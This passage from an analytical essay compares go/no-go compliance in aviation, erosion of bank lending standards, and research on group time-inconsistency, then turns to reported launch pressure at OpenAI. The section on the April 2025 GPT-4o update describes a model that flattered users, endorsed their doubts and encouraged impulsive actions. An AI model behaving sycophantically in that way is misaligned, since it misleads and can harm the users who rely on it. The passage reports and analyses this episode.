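| Cost of stopping | A day or more, sometimes weeks | Some time and fuel, and the risk of a go-around | A few minutes, unless the team finds a problem |
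| Who may stop | The launch director, engineers, the range or a computer | Either pilot, in principle | Anyone on the team, in principle |
| How often people use the rule | Every countdown | Checks on every flight, but few go-arounds | Every operation |
| Whether others see breaches | Many people at the time | Flight data record them, but managers may not look | Seldom, and records can hide them |
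| Compliance | No published count | About 3% to 5% | High on paper, partial when observed |

A measurable trigger doesn't ensure that people follow go/no-go criteria. Pilots can read their speed and height to within a few knots and feet, yet they comply least of the three groups. Making it easy to stop isn't enough either, because surgical teams skip checks that take seconds, while NASA has called off launches that took months to prepare.

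Frequent use has no consistent effect on how well people follow a procedure. Surgical teams use their checklist every day and may come to treat it as a formality. Pilots rarely go around on real flights, and this could make them reluctant to do it. FlightGlobal estimates that a short-haul pilot goes around about once a year and a long-haul pilot once every five to ten years. In Presage's survey, pilots who had landed were as confident in their ability to go around as pilots who had gone around, but they said that not wanting to deal with the demands of a go-around had influenced them slightly more (1.63 compared with 1.44 on the four-point scale).

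There is better evidence that it helps to have someone else who is willing to speak up. Pilots who went around were four times as likely to remember a prompt as those who didn't, and Porter's crews went around more often after the airline required them to speak. But a pilot who has formal permission to stop may not be able to use it. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, describes a business jet that crashed in 2019 after repeatedly breaking its stability criteria. The pilot flying had asked, "Do I need to go around?" and the other pilot, who was his boss, said no.

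Compliance also seems to depend on whether others see breaches and act on them. CAST found that go-around compliance varied most between airlines, but could not explain why. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis privately that their crews complied almost 100% of the time, which suggests that low compliance is not inevitable. Managers who gave realistic figures for their own airline felt more urgency about the problem, but there were only 14 of them. The children's hospital example shows that a record is useful only if it reflects what people did. An AI company's statement that it followed its safety framework could be misleading for the same reason.

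None of this is strong proof, because the three fields differ in many other ways and the airlines that improved changed several things at once. Blajev and Curtis recommend following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also suggest automatic cockpit alerts, which they think could be the most effective measure because an alert doesn't depend on a junior pilot's willingness to contradict a captain.

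## How lending standards erode in banking booms

A banker who makes a bad loan may not find out for years. Banks have long set lending limits in advance, and those limits can weaken even without a deadline or emergency. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England ruined the three largest banks in Florence by defaulting on his loans. In the fifteenth, the Medici bank wrote strict bans on lending to kings and princes into its branches' founding agreements, but it began to make exceptions. It eventually lent heavily to Edward IV and Charles the Bold, whose defaults contributed to the bank's decline.

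### Disaster myopia

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) use this history to illustrate disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare, severe loss, especially when none has occurred for a long time. They trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a crisis seems less likely as memories of the last one fade. And once a danger seems unlikely enough, busy managers treat its probability as zero.

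Records of past crises do little to correct this. A few centuries of records give a good estimate of flood risk on a plain that floods about once in 25 years, if the climate is stable. But economies change so much between crises that bankers can always argue that the last one is irrelevant. In the 1970s, for example, they could point out that the International Monetary Fund had not existed during the defaults of the 1930s.

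Lending to foreign countries also tends to look safe until shortly before it goes wrong. Of about 800 foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments during the decade. By 1937, 84% were at least partly in default. Guttentag and Herring cite a study of interest rates on loans to Latin America from 1976 to 1980. The rates implied that lenders thought the risk of default was falling in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. Latin America's debt crisis began in August 1982. That December, nine large American banks had claims on Brazil and Mexico equal to 94% of their capital, the money available to absorb losses.

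Lowering an estimate of crisis risk after a quiet decade can be reasonable, because the quiet is some evidence of safety. If someone initially considers every yearly probability of a crisis equally plausible, then after *n* years without one, a standard formula puts the chance of a crisis next year at 1/(*n* + 2). That is about 8% after ten years and 2% after 48. The estimate never reaches zero, and the formula holds only if the danger stays constant, whereas debts usually grow during a boom. Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a crisis, because the true probability remains unknown.

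### How a prudent bank loses its customers

Suppose a one-year loan of $100 costs any bank $5 in interest and staff, plus $1 on average for ordinary defaults. Each year there is also a 2% chance of a crisis in which the bank would lose half the loan, which adds another $1 on average. A prudent bank must charge at least 7% to break even. A bank that ignores the risk of a crisis can charge 6%, so it gets the customers.

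The prudent bank is right, but it could be a long time before anyone notices, because the other bank appears to be covering its costs until a crisis occurs. The chance of ten years without a crisis is 82%, and the chance of 34 years without one is about 50%.

The prudent bank could keep its customers by also charging 6%. It would then expect to lose $1 on every loan, but its accounts would not show this until the crisis came. Outsiders could not tell it from the bank that had forgotten about crises. Low interest rates in a boom are weak evidence of bad judgment, because some lenders may understand the danger but charge low rates anyway to keep their customers.

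Guttentag and Herring think lending standards eroded in the 1970s. In a survey they cite, 70% of banks rated aggressive pricing by lenders entering new markets as a very important pressure on their margins. Pressure also came from inside the banks. Loan officers brought in visible profits and gained influence over policy, while the staff responsible for limiting risk lost it. Many loan officers could also expect to change jobs before a loan went bad.

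### Loosening standards to protect a reputation

Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, showed how standards could fall even if every manager understood the risks. In Rajan's theory, managers are rational but care about their short-term reputations. The theory's two main assumptions, according to *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2017), are that managers can briefly make their earnings look better than they are, and that investors judge managers more by their results in normal times than by those in a recession, when investors expect every bank to do badly.

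A bank manager may discover that some of the bank's loans will never be repaid. Calling them in would mean reporting a loss while other banks are reporting profits, and investors would blame the manager. Lending the borrowers more money hides the problem for now. If a recession then hits every bank, the manager can admit the losses along with everyone else and attract little blame. Each bank's lending policy therefore depends on what the others are doing, so banks loosen and tighten their standards together.

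Banks may also copy each other because they expect a government rescue. Guttentag and Herring point out that a government can let one reckless bank fail, but will probably help if all of them are in trouble.

Neither of these explanations requires a mistaken belief. Better information about past crises might correct disaster myopia, but Rajan's manager already knows the loans are bad. That manager needs different incentives, such as pay that depends on how loans turn out years later.

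### Mortgage lending before 2008

The American mortgage boom provides much better data on lending standards. Subprime mortgages, which go mostly to people with poor or short credit histories, grew from 9% of new mortgage lending in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, analyzed more than 50 million mortgage applications from those years. They tracked how the share that lenders denied in each of 387 metropolitan areas changed as local lending grew, adjusting for house prices, income, unemployment and other conditions.

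Subprime lenders became less selective where demand grew faster. When the number of applications (on a logarithmic scale) rose by one standard deviation, the denial rate fell by 4 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of competing lenders reduced it by 3 points. Established subprime lenders also denied fewer applicants when newcomers took a larger share of the local market. The newcomers could borrow at 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for established lenders. Missed payments later rose more sharply in areas where applications had grown faster.

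Dell'Ariccia and colleagues tested whether lenders denied fewer people because the applicants were better. They used nearly 5 million decisions from 2000 to predict how lenders would have treated later applicants by the old standards. Subprime denial rates still fell more than predicted where applications grew faster. But the researchers had no credit scores, so they could not fully rule out that the applicants were better. As applications increased, standards for ordinary mortgages did not fall in the same way. In the published version of the paper, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) also found that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

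These results support the claim that growth and competition weaken standards, but they don't show that lenders forgot about crises. Dell’Ariccia and colleagues prefer to explain the weaker standards by a change in who applies for loans. Banks normally have to screen carefully because other banks have already rejected some of their applicants. In a boom, more applicants are new to the market, so a smaller share have been rejected elsewhere and careful screening is less profitable. Screening less can then be sensible for each bank, even though it leaves the banking system with worse loans.

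### Did shareholders see the danger?

Bank shareholders lose heavily in a crisis and can sell at any time, so they have good reason to watch for one. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) examines whether they do, using data from 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. It compares how fast bank lending grew relative to the economy over three years with how bank shares performed afterward.

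The chance that bank shares would crash within three years, meaning a fall of more than 30% in a single quarter, was normally 19.3%. It rose by 5.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra credit growth. If shareholders had recognized this, they would have paid less for the shares, and those who bought at the lower price would on average have earned more afterwards as compensation for the risk. Baron and Xiong found the opposite. After the largest booms, bank shares returned an average of 37.3% less than safe short-term investments over three years. (The figure is logarithmic and corresponds to a loss of roughly 31%.)

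Overoptimism is a better explanation than a greater appetite for risk for why investors would hold bank shares at an expected loss. A greater appetite for risk might lead them to accept a small reward, but not an expected loss. Baron and Xiong defined a large boom using only information available at the time, and their results held when they left out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. However, the large booms amounted to only 19 separate episodes.

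The finding also weakens the idea that bankers took risks against their shareholders' wishes. If shareholders overlooked the danger too, giving them more control over a bank would not make it more cautious.

### The bankers' own homes

Shareholders may have known less than the people who handled the loans. After 2008, many people suspected that Wall Street had sold mortgage securities knowing that the housing market would collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this suspicion by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

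The study sampled 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of packaging mortgages into securities, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It compared them with 400 financial analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold property.

When a manager sells bad securities for a bonus, the sales don't show whether the manager is mistaken or cynical. Managers' own home purchases can help show which, because no employer pays a bonus for them. Managers who expected a crash would have sold some of their property, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows how many times per 100 homeowners each group bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one.

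| Year | Securitization managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The securitization managers bought more homes than either comparison group in all three years, although only the 2005 difference from the analysts was clearly significant after adjusting for age and homes already owned. They also sold homes slightly less often than the analysts did. Over the decade, their trades reduced their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew best what was coming.

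Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise that home purchases reveal people's views of the housing market "somewhat flimsy", since people who were betting against housing also bought mansions. People buy homes to live in, and the securitization managers had more new money to spend, as their average income when buying a home rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But they sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, and they would probably have kept them if they had bought them purely to enjoy.

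The study is good evidence against the idea that many managers secretly expected house prices to crash. It is weaker evidence on whether they knew that particular subprime loans were bad, because they were not subprime borrowers themselves. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways. Incentives could still have mattered, because a manager whose bonus depended on rising house prices may have found it easier to believe that prices would keep rising.

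### A buffer designed in advance

After the crisis, bank regulators designed a precommitment against the next boom. In *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, tells countries to make banks hold extra capital when lending grows too fast. When trouble comes, the authorities release this buffer so banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The buffer may also slow the boom by making loans more expensive, but the committee treats this as a side benefit. The buffer can therefore be useful even if banks' judgment does not improve.

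The guide for setting it starts with the ratio of private credit to GDP, the value of a country's annual output. The gap, *G*, is the number of percentage points by which this ratio exceeds its long-term trend. According to the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*, the suggested buffer is zero for a gap of up to 2 points and 2.5% for a gap above 10. In between, it is

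buffer (%) = 0.3125 × *G* − 0.625.

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need an extra $1.25 billion of capital.

National authorities don't have to follow the formula. The Basel Committee expects them to calculate and publish the result, but also to use their own judgment and explain their decisions. One reason is that the gap can widen because GDP has fallen, even when lending has not grown. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the measure but defends it as a reliable single indicator across many countries and crises. But a long boom raises the trend, so a level of debt that would once have called for a buffer can come to look normal, as damaged O-rings did at NASA.

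The committee dealt more firmly with competition. Banks must hold the buffer set by the country where they lend, up to 2.5%, even if they are based elsewhere. A foreign bank therefore can't undercut local banks by avoiding the requirement. Authorities can reduce the buffer immediately but normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising it, so the authorities have to recognize a boom well before it ends.

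Countries had little time to build capital buffers before the pandemic. The countercyclical capital buffer regime took full effect only in January 2019, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Guiding principles for the operationalisation of a sectoral countercyclical capital buffer* (2019). Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) reviewed 33 countries and found that many more had set a positive buffer in recent years, and that many released it when Covid-19 arrived. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and had raised it to 2% by July 2023. The United States had no buffer to release because it had never set one above zero.

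The pandemic tested whether authorities would release a buffer, but it was not a collapse caused by reckless lending. Since then, some authorities have adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold even when risks seem ordinary, so less depends on anyone noticing a boom in time. The Basel Committee published a report on these buffers in November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024).

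### Erosion without a hot moment

Lending standards fell over several years and at many companies at once. The securitization managers had plenty of time to think before buying a second home, so a waiting period would probably not have changed their minds. Waiting a week can protect a bank from rushing into another bad deal, but a bank that keeps its old standards through a long boom may lose its customers unless a rule also binds its competitors.

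Bankers who set a lending limit in 2005, even with no deal pending, would probably have relied on the same optimistic view of house prices as everyone else. How recently they had seen a crisis may matter more than whether a deal was pending. The Basel Committee wrote its guidance two years after the 2008 crash, when most people still remembered that banks could fail. The people who write each later revision will remember the crash less well.

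Outside reviewers may not help much if they come from the same industry. An expert from another AI developer wouldn't face the launch deadline, but may be as used to the risk as the company's own staff.

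## Whether findings about individuals apply to companies

A skeptic could accept all the results of the experiments on hunger, stress and rivalry and still doubt that they apply to a company. In most of those experiments, researchers put individuals in an unusual state for a few minutes and watched what they did, whereas the bankers who loosened lending standards had years to think.

A release decision at a frontier developer can take weeks and pass through testers, lawyers, managers and perhaps a board. They write down their results and reasons, so someone who was tired or excited at the time can reread the file days later. Their separate mistakes also partly cancel. If nine people make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their average judgment is a third as large. On this view, a company can decide without anyone being in a hot state.

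Economists' experiments give some support to skeptics who doubt that findings about individuals apply to companies. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, and are less affected by biases and limited reasoning. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 25 years of experimental games.

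But errors cancel only if they are independent. A deadline or a rival's launch may push all nine people the same way, and averaging their views would not remove that shared error. A company could also judge worse under pressure because one person's state of mind determines the outcome, or because bad news doesn't reach its leaders. Even if nobody is in a hot state, a company could abandon its own plan because of how it combines its members' views.

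### When one person carries the group

If the chief executive makes the decision alone, findings about individuals apply to the company as much as they apply to that executive. A committee of equals is not always safer, because one member can sometimes win over the rest.

*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) describes a 1987 experiment in which groups of three chose between a safe option and a gamble. When the researchers described the options as losses, a lone supporter of the gamble prevailed over the other two members in six of eight groups. When they described them as gains, a lone supporter of the safe option prevailed in five of six. The result suggests that a minority can win if its argument fits the way everyone already sees the choice, although there were very few groups and the pattern mostly disappeared when members communicated by computer. If a rival's announcement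 makes waiting look like a loss, one determined executive might persuade a committee that had been inclined to wait.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer studied whether groups make less hawkish foreign policy decisions than individuals. In *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), he said that group deliberation probably does not reduce this kind of risk-taking.

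### What reaches the top

A calm chief executive can still decide badly if the worrying evidence never reaches them. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies, with more than 17,000 participants, in which groups spent most of their time discussing information that all the members already had.

Suppose four people each know the same three reasons to launch, and each also knows one different reason to wait. If the reasons are equally strong, each person knows more reasons to launch than to wait, and so favors launching. Together they have four reasons to wait and three to launch, but they will not notice this if they discuss only what they have in common. Sunstein's *Group Judgments* examines why groups fail to draw out what their members know. People may take their colleagues' agreement as a sign that their own information is unimportant,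 or keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

This can happen in any meeting, and the meta-analysis doesn't show that pressure makes it worse. A deadline plausibly would, because it leaves less time to talk. The best evidence comes from organizations. The officials with final authority over Challenger never heard about the engineers' objections, and the FDA consulted expert committees less often about drugs with a review deadline. Because this evidence is about organizations and doesn't depend on anyone's emotions, the skeptic's objection doesn't weaken it.

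### A group can reverse itself when no member does

Jackson and Yariv showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a 2011 working paper published in revised form in 2015, that a group whose members have different discount factors can be time-inconsistent even if every member is consistent. A discount factor is the number by which someone multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay, so a lower factor means less patience.

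Suppose a group has two members with equal weight, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. It chooses whatever gives the higher average value. It can have a benefit of 10 now or 13.5 next period:

- 10 now is worth 10 to both members, so the average is 10.
- 13.5 next period is worth 12.15 to the patient member and 6.75 to the impatient one, so the average is 9.45.

The group takes the 10. Now suppose it considers the same pair one period ahead:

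- 10 next period is worth 9 and 5, so the average is 7.00.
- 13.5 the period after is worth about 10.94 and 3.38, so the average is 7.16.

This time the group prefers to wait. Both members are consistent, since the patient one prefers the 13.5 in both cases and the impatient one prefers the 10. But the value the impatient member places on a benefit shrinks faster with delay, so that member has less influence on decisions about the distant future. The table shows how large the later benefit must be for the group to wait one extra period.

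| When the 10 is available | Smallest later benefit worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| Now | 14.29 |
| In one period | 13.21 |
| In two periods | 12.41 |
| In three periods | 11.88 |

At a company, the 10 might be the value of launching this quarter and the 13.5 the value of launching a better-tested model next quarter. A committee considering the choice a quarter earlier would plan to wait, but when this quarter came, it would launch. Its members would not have become excited, changed their minds about either value or learned anything new.

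Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. Suppose a group's members have different discount factors, and the group uses a single smooth formula that ranks one option above another whenever every member does. If the formula is also time-consistent, it must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. They conclude that any group that gives weight to more than one member's preferences will either need commitment devices or reverse its decisions over time. A domineering chief executive would solve this problem but would expose the company to one person's biases.

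Voting avoids the reversal in a simple case like this one. Each committee member would vote the same way on the 10 and the 13.5 at either date, so the majority would not change. But Jackson and Yariv showed that voting produces cycles when there are enough plans to choose from. A majority may prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever decides the order of the votes can then influence which plan wins.

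### Does the theorem prove too much?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem conflates time consistency with other properties. They distinguish three:

- **Time consistency:** a group that plans to wait still prefers to wait when the date comes.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks the options ahead of it in the same way whatever the date.
- **Stationarity:** on any one date, the group's ranking of two options stays the same if both move equally far into the future.

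Any two of these imply the third. The group in the example made both comparisons from the same date, so it violated only stationarity. It will abandon its plan only if it gives its members equal weight again next period, as time invariance requires.

Millner and Heal showed that the group can keep to its plan if the members' weights change in proportion to their discount factors. In the example, the weights would move from 50% each to about 64% for the patient member and 36% for the impatient one. In the next period, waiting for the 13.5 would be worth about 10.22 to the group, more than 10, so it would wait as planned.

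Millner and Heal argue that changing weights can be fair by imagining twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides the money equally between Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share. A time-invariant planner would divide the remaining money equally again, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings, which most people would consider unfair. Millner and Heal think time invariance more plausibly describes a nation that discovers oil, because each generation decides afresh how much to extract and those who made the earlier plan have no say.

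A release committee may be more like the oil nation, because its membership changes and a patient member doesn't automatically gain influence as the launch approaches. The company could agree in advance to give its head of safety more say as the date gets closer, but that would itself be a precommitment. The theorem therefore shows that a company can reverse itself without anyone being in a hot state, but not that companies usually do.

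Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed present bias, meaning they were more impatient about immediate benefits than later ones. Fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal point out that nobody had to decide whether to keep an earlier plan, so these experiments tested only stationarity.

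### Two experiments with opposite results

Researchers in France and Pakistan asked groups to decide again at a later date, and reached opposite conclusions. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, recruited 60 people at the University of Rennes for three sessions over eight weeks. Participants stated, both alone and in groups of five, how much money they would accept sooner instead of a larger sum four or eight weeks later. Before each group decision, the members held four anonymous straw polls and saw one another's answers. They then voted, and the middle answer became the group's decision.

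The groups made patient decisions, accepting nothing less than the full later sum, 81% of the time, compared with 42% for individuals. Individuals changed their answers between sessions in ways that violated time consistency, but the groups showed no significant violations. The researchers also calculated what a planner who combined the members' individual answers would have chosen, and those choices were inconsistent. So the groups' consistency seems to have come from the polls and the vote, during which most people moved toward patience.

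However, the experiment had only 12 groups, and anyone who always waits for the full sum is automatically consistent. So it shows that groups can agree on a simple patient policy, but not that they would be consistent if they saw a serious drawback to waiting.

Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, studied 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers decided, both alone and in randomly formed pairs, how many household visits to make on each of two days a week apart. They made these decisions a week before the first day and again on the day itself. On the first day, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to that day than they had a week earlier, and pairs about 13% fewer. The more present-biased member of each pair had the greater influence on its decisions.

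In an earlier version with university students, described in Chaudhry (2023), *The Citizen and the State*, pairs were also more present-biased than individuals. The bias was stronger when the two members' discount rates differed more, and weaker when one member had much more bargaining power. Both patterns fit Jackson and Yariv's theory, in which disagreement makes a group's choices inconsistent over time and letting one member decide alone removes the inconsistency.

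| | Rennes | Pakistan (health workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Two |
| How the group decided | Straw polls, then a majority vote | Joint decision by the pair |
| What it chose | When to receive money | When to do work |
| Earliest consequence | Payment the next day | Work the same day |
| Groups compared with individuals | More patient and consistent | More present-biased |

Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. A pair has no majority to outvote its less patient member. *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups* (Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter, 2021) cites an experiment by Shapiro in which groups of four were more patient than individuals but pairs were not. People may also find it easier to be patient about money they can't get until tomorrow than about work they have to start today.

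In an experiment with 753 people, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues found that groups of three were more patient than individuals because the most patient member tended to prevail. This happened even when only one member stood to gain much from waiting. Talking without having to agree did not make people more patient, so having to decide together seems to have mattered. The experiment did not test whether groups kept to their plans.

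A release committee usually has more than two members, like the groups in Rennes, but it faces an immediate cost, like the participants in Pakistan. The groups in the money experiments also knew exactly how much they would gain by waiting. At the company with nine days left, the cost of delay is fairly clear, but nobody knows what the laboratory study will find. The head of safety may therefore find it harder to persuade colleagues to wait than the patient members of those groups did.

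### Whether groups correct their members' biases

Discounting is only one possible source of error. Kerr and colleagues looked for studies of 15 biases that compared groups with individuals. They found fewer than 30, and only one study each for seven of the biases. Groups sometimes reduced a bias, sometimes reproduced it and sometimes amplified it. Amplification was the most common, but not by enough to support a general rule.

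Whether a group is less biased than its members depends largely on how it reaches its decision. If five people decide by majority and each independently has a 60% chance of making a biased choice, the group has a 68% chance of making it. If each person's chance is only 30%, the group's falls to 16%. Majority voting therefore makes a biased choice more likely when each member's chance of making it is above 50%, and less likely when it is below. Discussion helps more when someone can demonstrate the right answer, because one member who finds it can convince the others. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* (Bottom, Ladha and Miller, 2002) found that majority rule did not reduce individual bias on the hardest probability problems it tested.

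Two of the biases Kerr and colleagues reviewed are especially relevant to a launch. In the one study they found on the subject, money already spent influenced groups more than individuals, and a company may have just spent a great deal training its model. Mock juries also tended to be influenced more than individual jurors by information they were legally required to ignore, such as a defendant's looks. Similarly, a rival's launch date has no bearing on how dangerous a model is, though it may bear on whether the company should accept the danger.

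Groups don't consistently do worse than individuals in competitive settings. *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list by Charness and Sutter, describes an auction experiment in which groups overbid more than individuals in only one of four versions, and experimental asset markets in which groups produced smaller price bubbles. Reducing a bias can also increase risk-taking. eLife's *Collective intelligence overcomes bias* reports an online experiment in which people in groups of two to eight became less averse to risks that were worth taking.

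These results suggest that a written threshold could also help a committee overcome its members' biases on launch day. Nobody can demonstrate that a risk is acceptable, so a committee is likely to settle that question by majority or by deferring to its leader. But one member can prove to the rest whether a test score exceeds a stated number. The threshold would help only if the dispute doesn't move to whether the test was valid.

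### Which findings carry over

Findings about individuals apply best to company decisions that one person dominates. They may also apply to the people who write a rule, since a small team drafting a safety framework could underestimate future pressure, as individuals do because of empathy gaps. The size of the laboratory effects does not carry over, because we cannot infer from a volunteer's few minutes of stress how much a month of launch preparations changes a committee's decision.

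The arguments for information loss and collective inconsistency don't depend on individual psychology. There is evidence that organizations lose information, though researchers have yet to establish how much worse pressure makes the problem. The theory behind collective inconsistency is sound, but the experimental results conflict, and none of the experiments involved companies.

An AI company could collect some of the missing evidence itself. Three months before a planned launch, it could privately ask each member of its release committee what they would decide for each of several possible test results. It could ask them again once the results were in, just before the final meeting, and record what else each member had learned since.

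If members had changed their answers without learning anything relevant, pressure on individuals would be a plausible explanation. If their answers had stayed the same but the committee abandoned its plan, the cause would more likely be how it combined their views or the influence of one member. If some members knew of a serious problem that never came up at the meeting, the company would know that relevant information hadn't reached the whole committee before it decided.

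## Signs of pressure in decisions to release AI models

No AI company appears to have published a record like that, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, court testimony and the companies' own statements. These sources often show whether a launch had a fixed date, whether a rival had just launched or was about to, how long the tests took and whether anyone objected. They rarely show how the people in charge weighed the evidence, which makes them much weaker evidence that pressure impaired anyone's judgment.

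### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that summer, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure for the model to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The article cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the article, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took one week.

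A representative of OpenAI's testing team gave a more favorable account. He had realized in April that time would be short, and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs, booked evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but added that "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

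Both accounts describe a fixed launch date and a single week of testing. The fallback plan was a sensible precommitment because it would have let OpenAI reject the new version without missing its date. But it depended on testers finding any serious problem within that week. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the report describes no danger that longer tests would have caught. The accounts are good evidence that a deadline shortened the testing, but not that OpenAI was wrong to launch.

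OpenAI ran the tests in its framework on GPT-4o, but the framework, like the FDA's deadlines, did not protect the time that staff wanted for testing. This supports a narrower claim than the newsletter Transformer's conclusion, based on reports of rushed testing at OpenAI, that companies will ignore their promises unless someone makes them comply.

In April 2025, less than a year after the spokesperson's promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing times further. According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, and that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. "This is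 when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Eight sources are a fairly strong basis for the reported test times. The times alone don't show that the tests got worse, since testers in 2023 were still inventing many of their methods and had fewer automated ones. The testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough is more worrying. To check it, someone would need to compare the tests staff thought necessary for each model with the tests they finished.

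### An update that felt "slightly off"

About two weeks later, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the decision to launch the update. The standard tests had gone well, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the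 update and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival. An employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to this model so quickly, but fast work isn't necessarily rushed. The account best fits the explanation that OpenAI trusted its measurements more than its testers' impressions. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem when NASA asked them for numbers.

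A release rule based only on test scores would not have prevented the mistake, because the scores were good, and it might even have made it easier to dismiss the testers. OpenAI instead promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It is hard to know how many good updates this would delay, because testers may often feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and nobody publicly explains those cases.

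### The "code red"

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several tests. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

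That Friday, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month to December 9 (Sun, 2025). The model came out on December 11, less than a month after its predecessor. Some employees had reportedly asked for a later date so that the company could improve the model further, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

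OpenAI disputed that it had rushed. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. Simo also said that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures.

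Simo's account and The Verge's report could both be mostly true, since a company can launch a nearly finished model a week or two early. The phrase "code red" may also overstate the alarm. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used the phrase before to focus staff on a single goal.

If The Verge was right, this is the clearest known example of OpenAI changing a launch date because of a rival. None of these reports alleges that OpenAI shortened safety testing, and the employees who objected seem to have wanted a better product. We cannot tell whether the decision came from competitive arousal or strategy. Kahn mentions speculation that Google's technical progress had caught OpenAI off guard, which would make strategy more plausible.

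### Acting before the tests are conclusive

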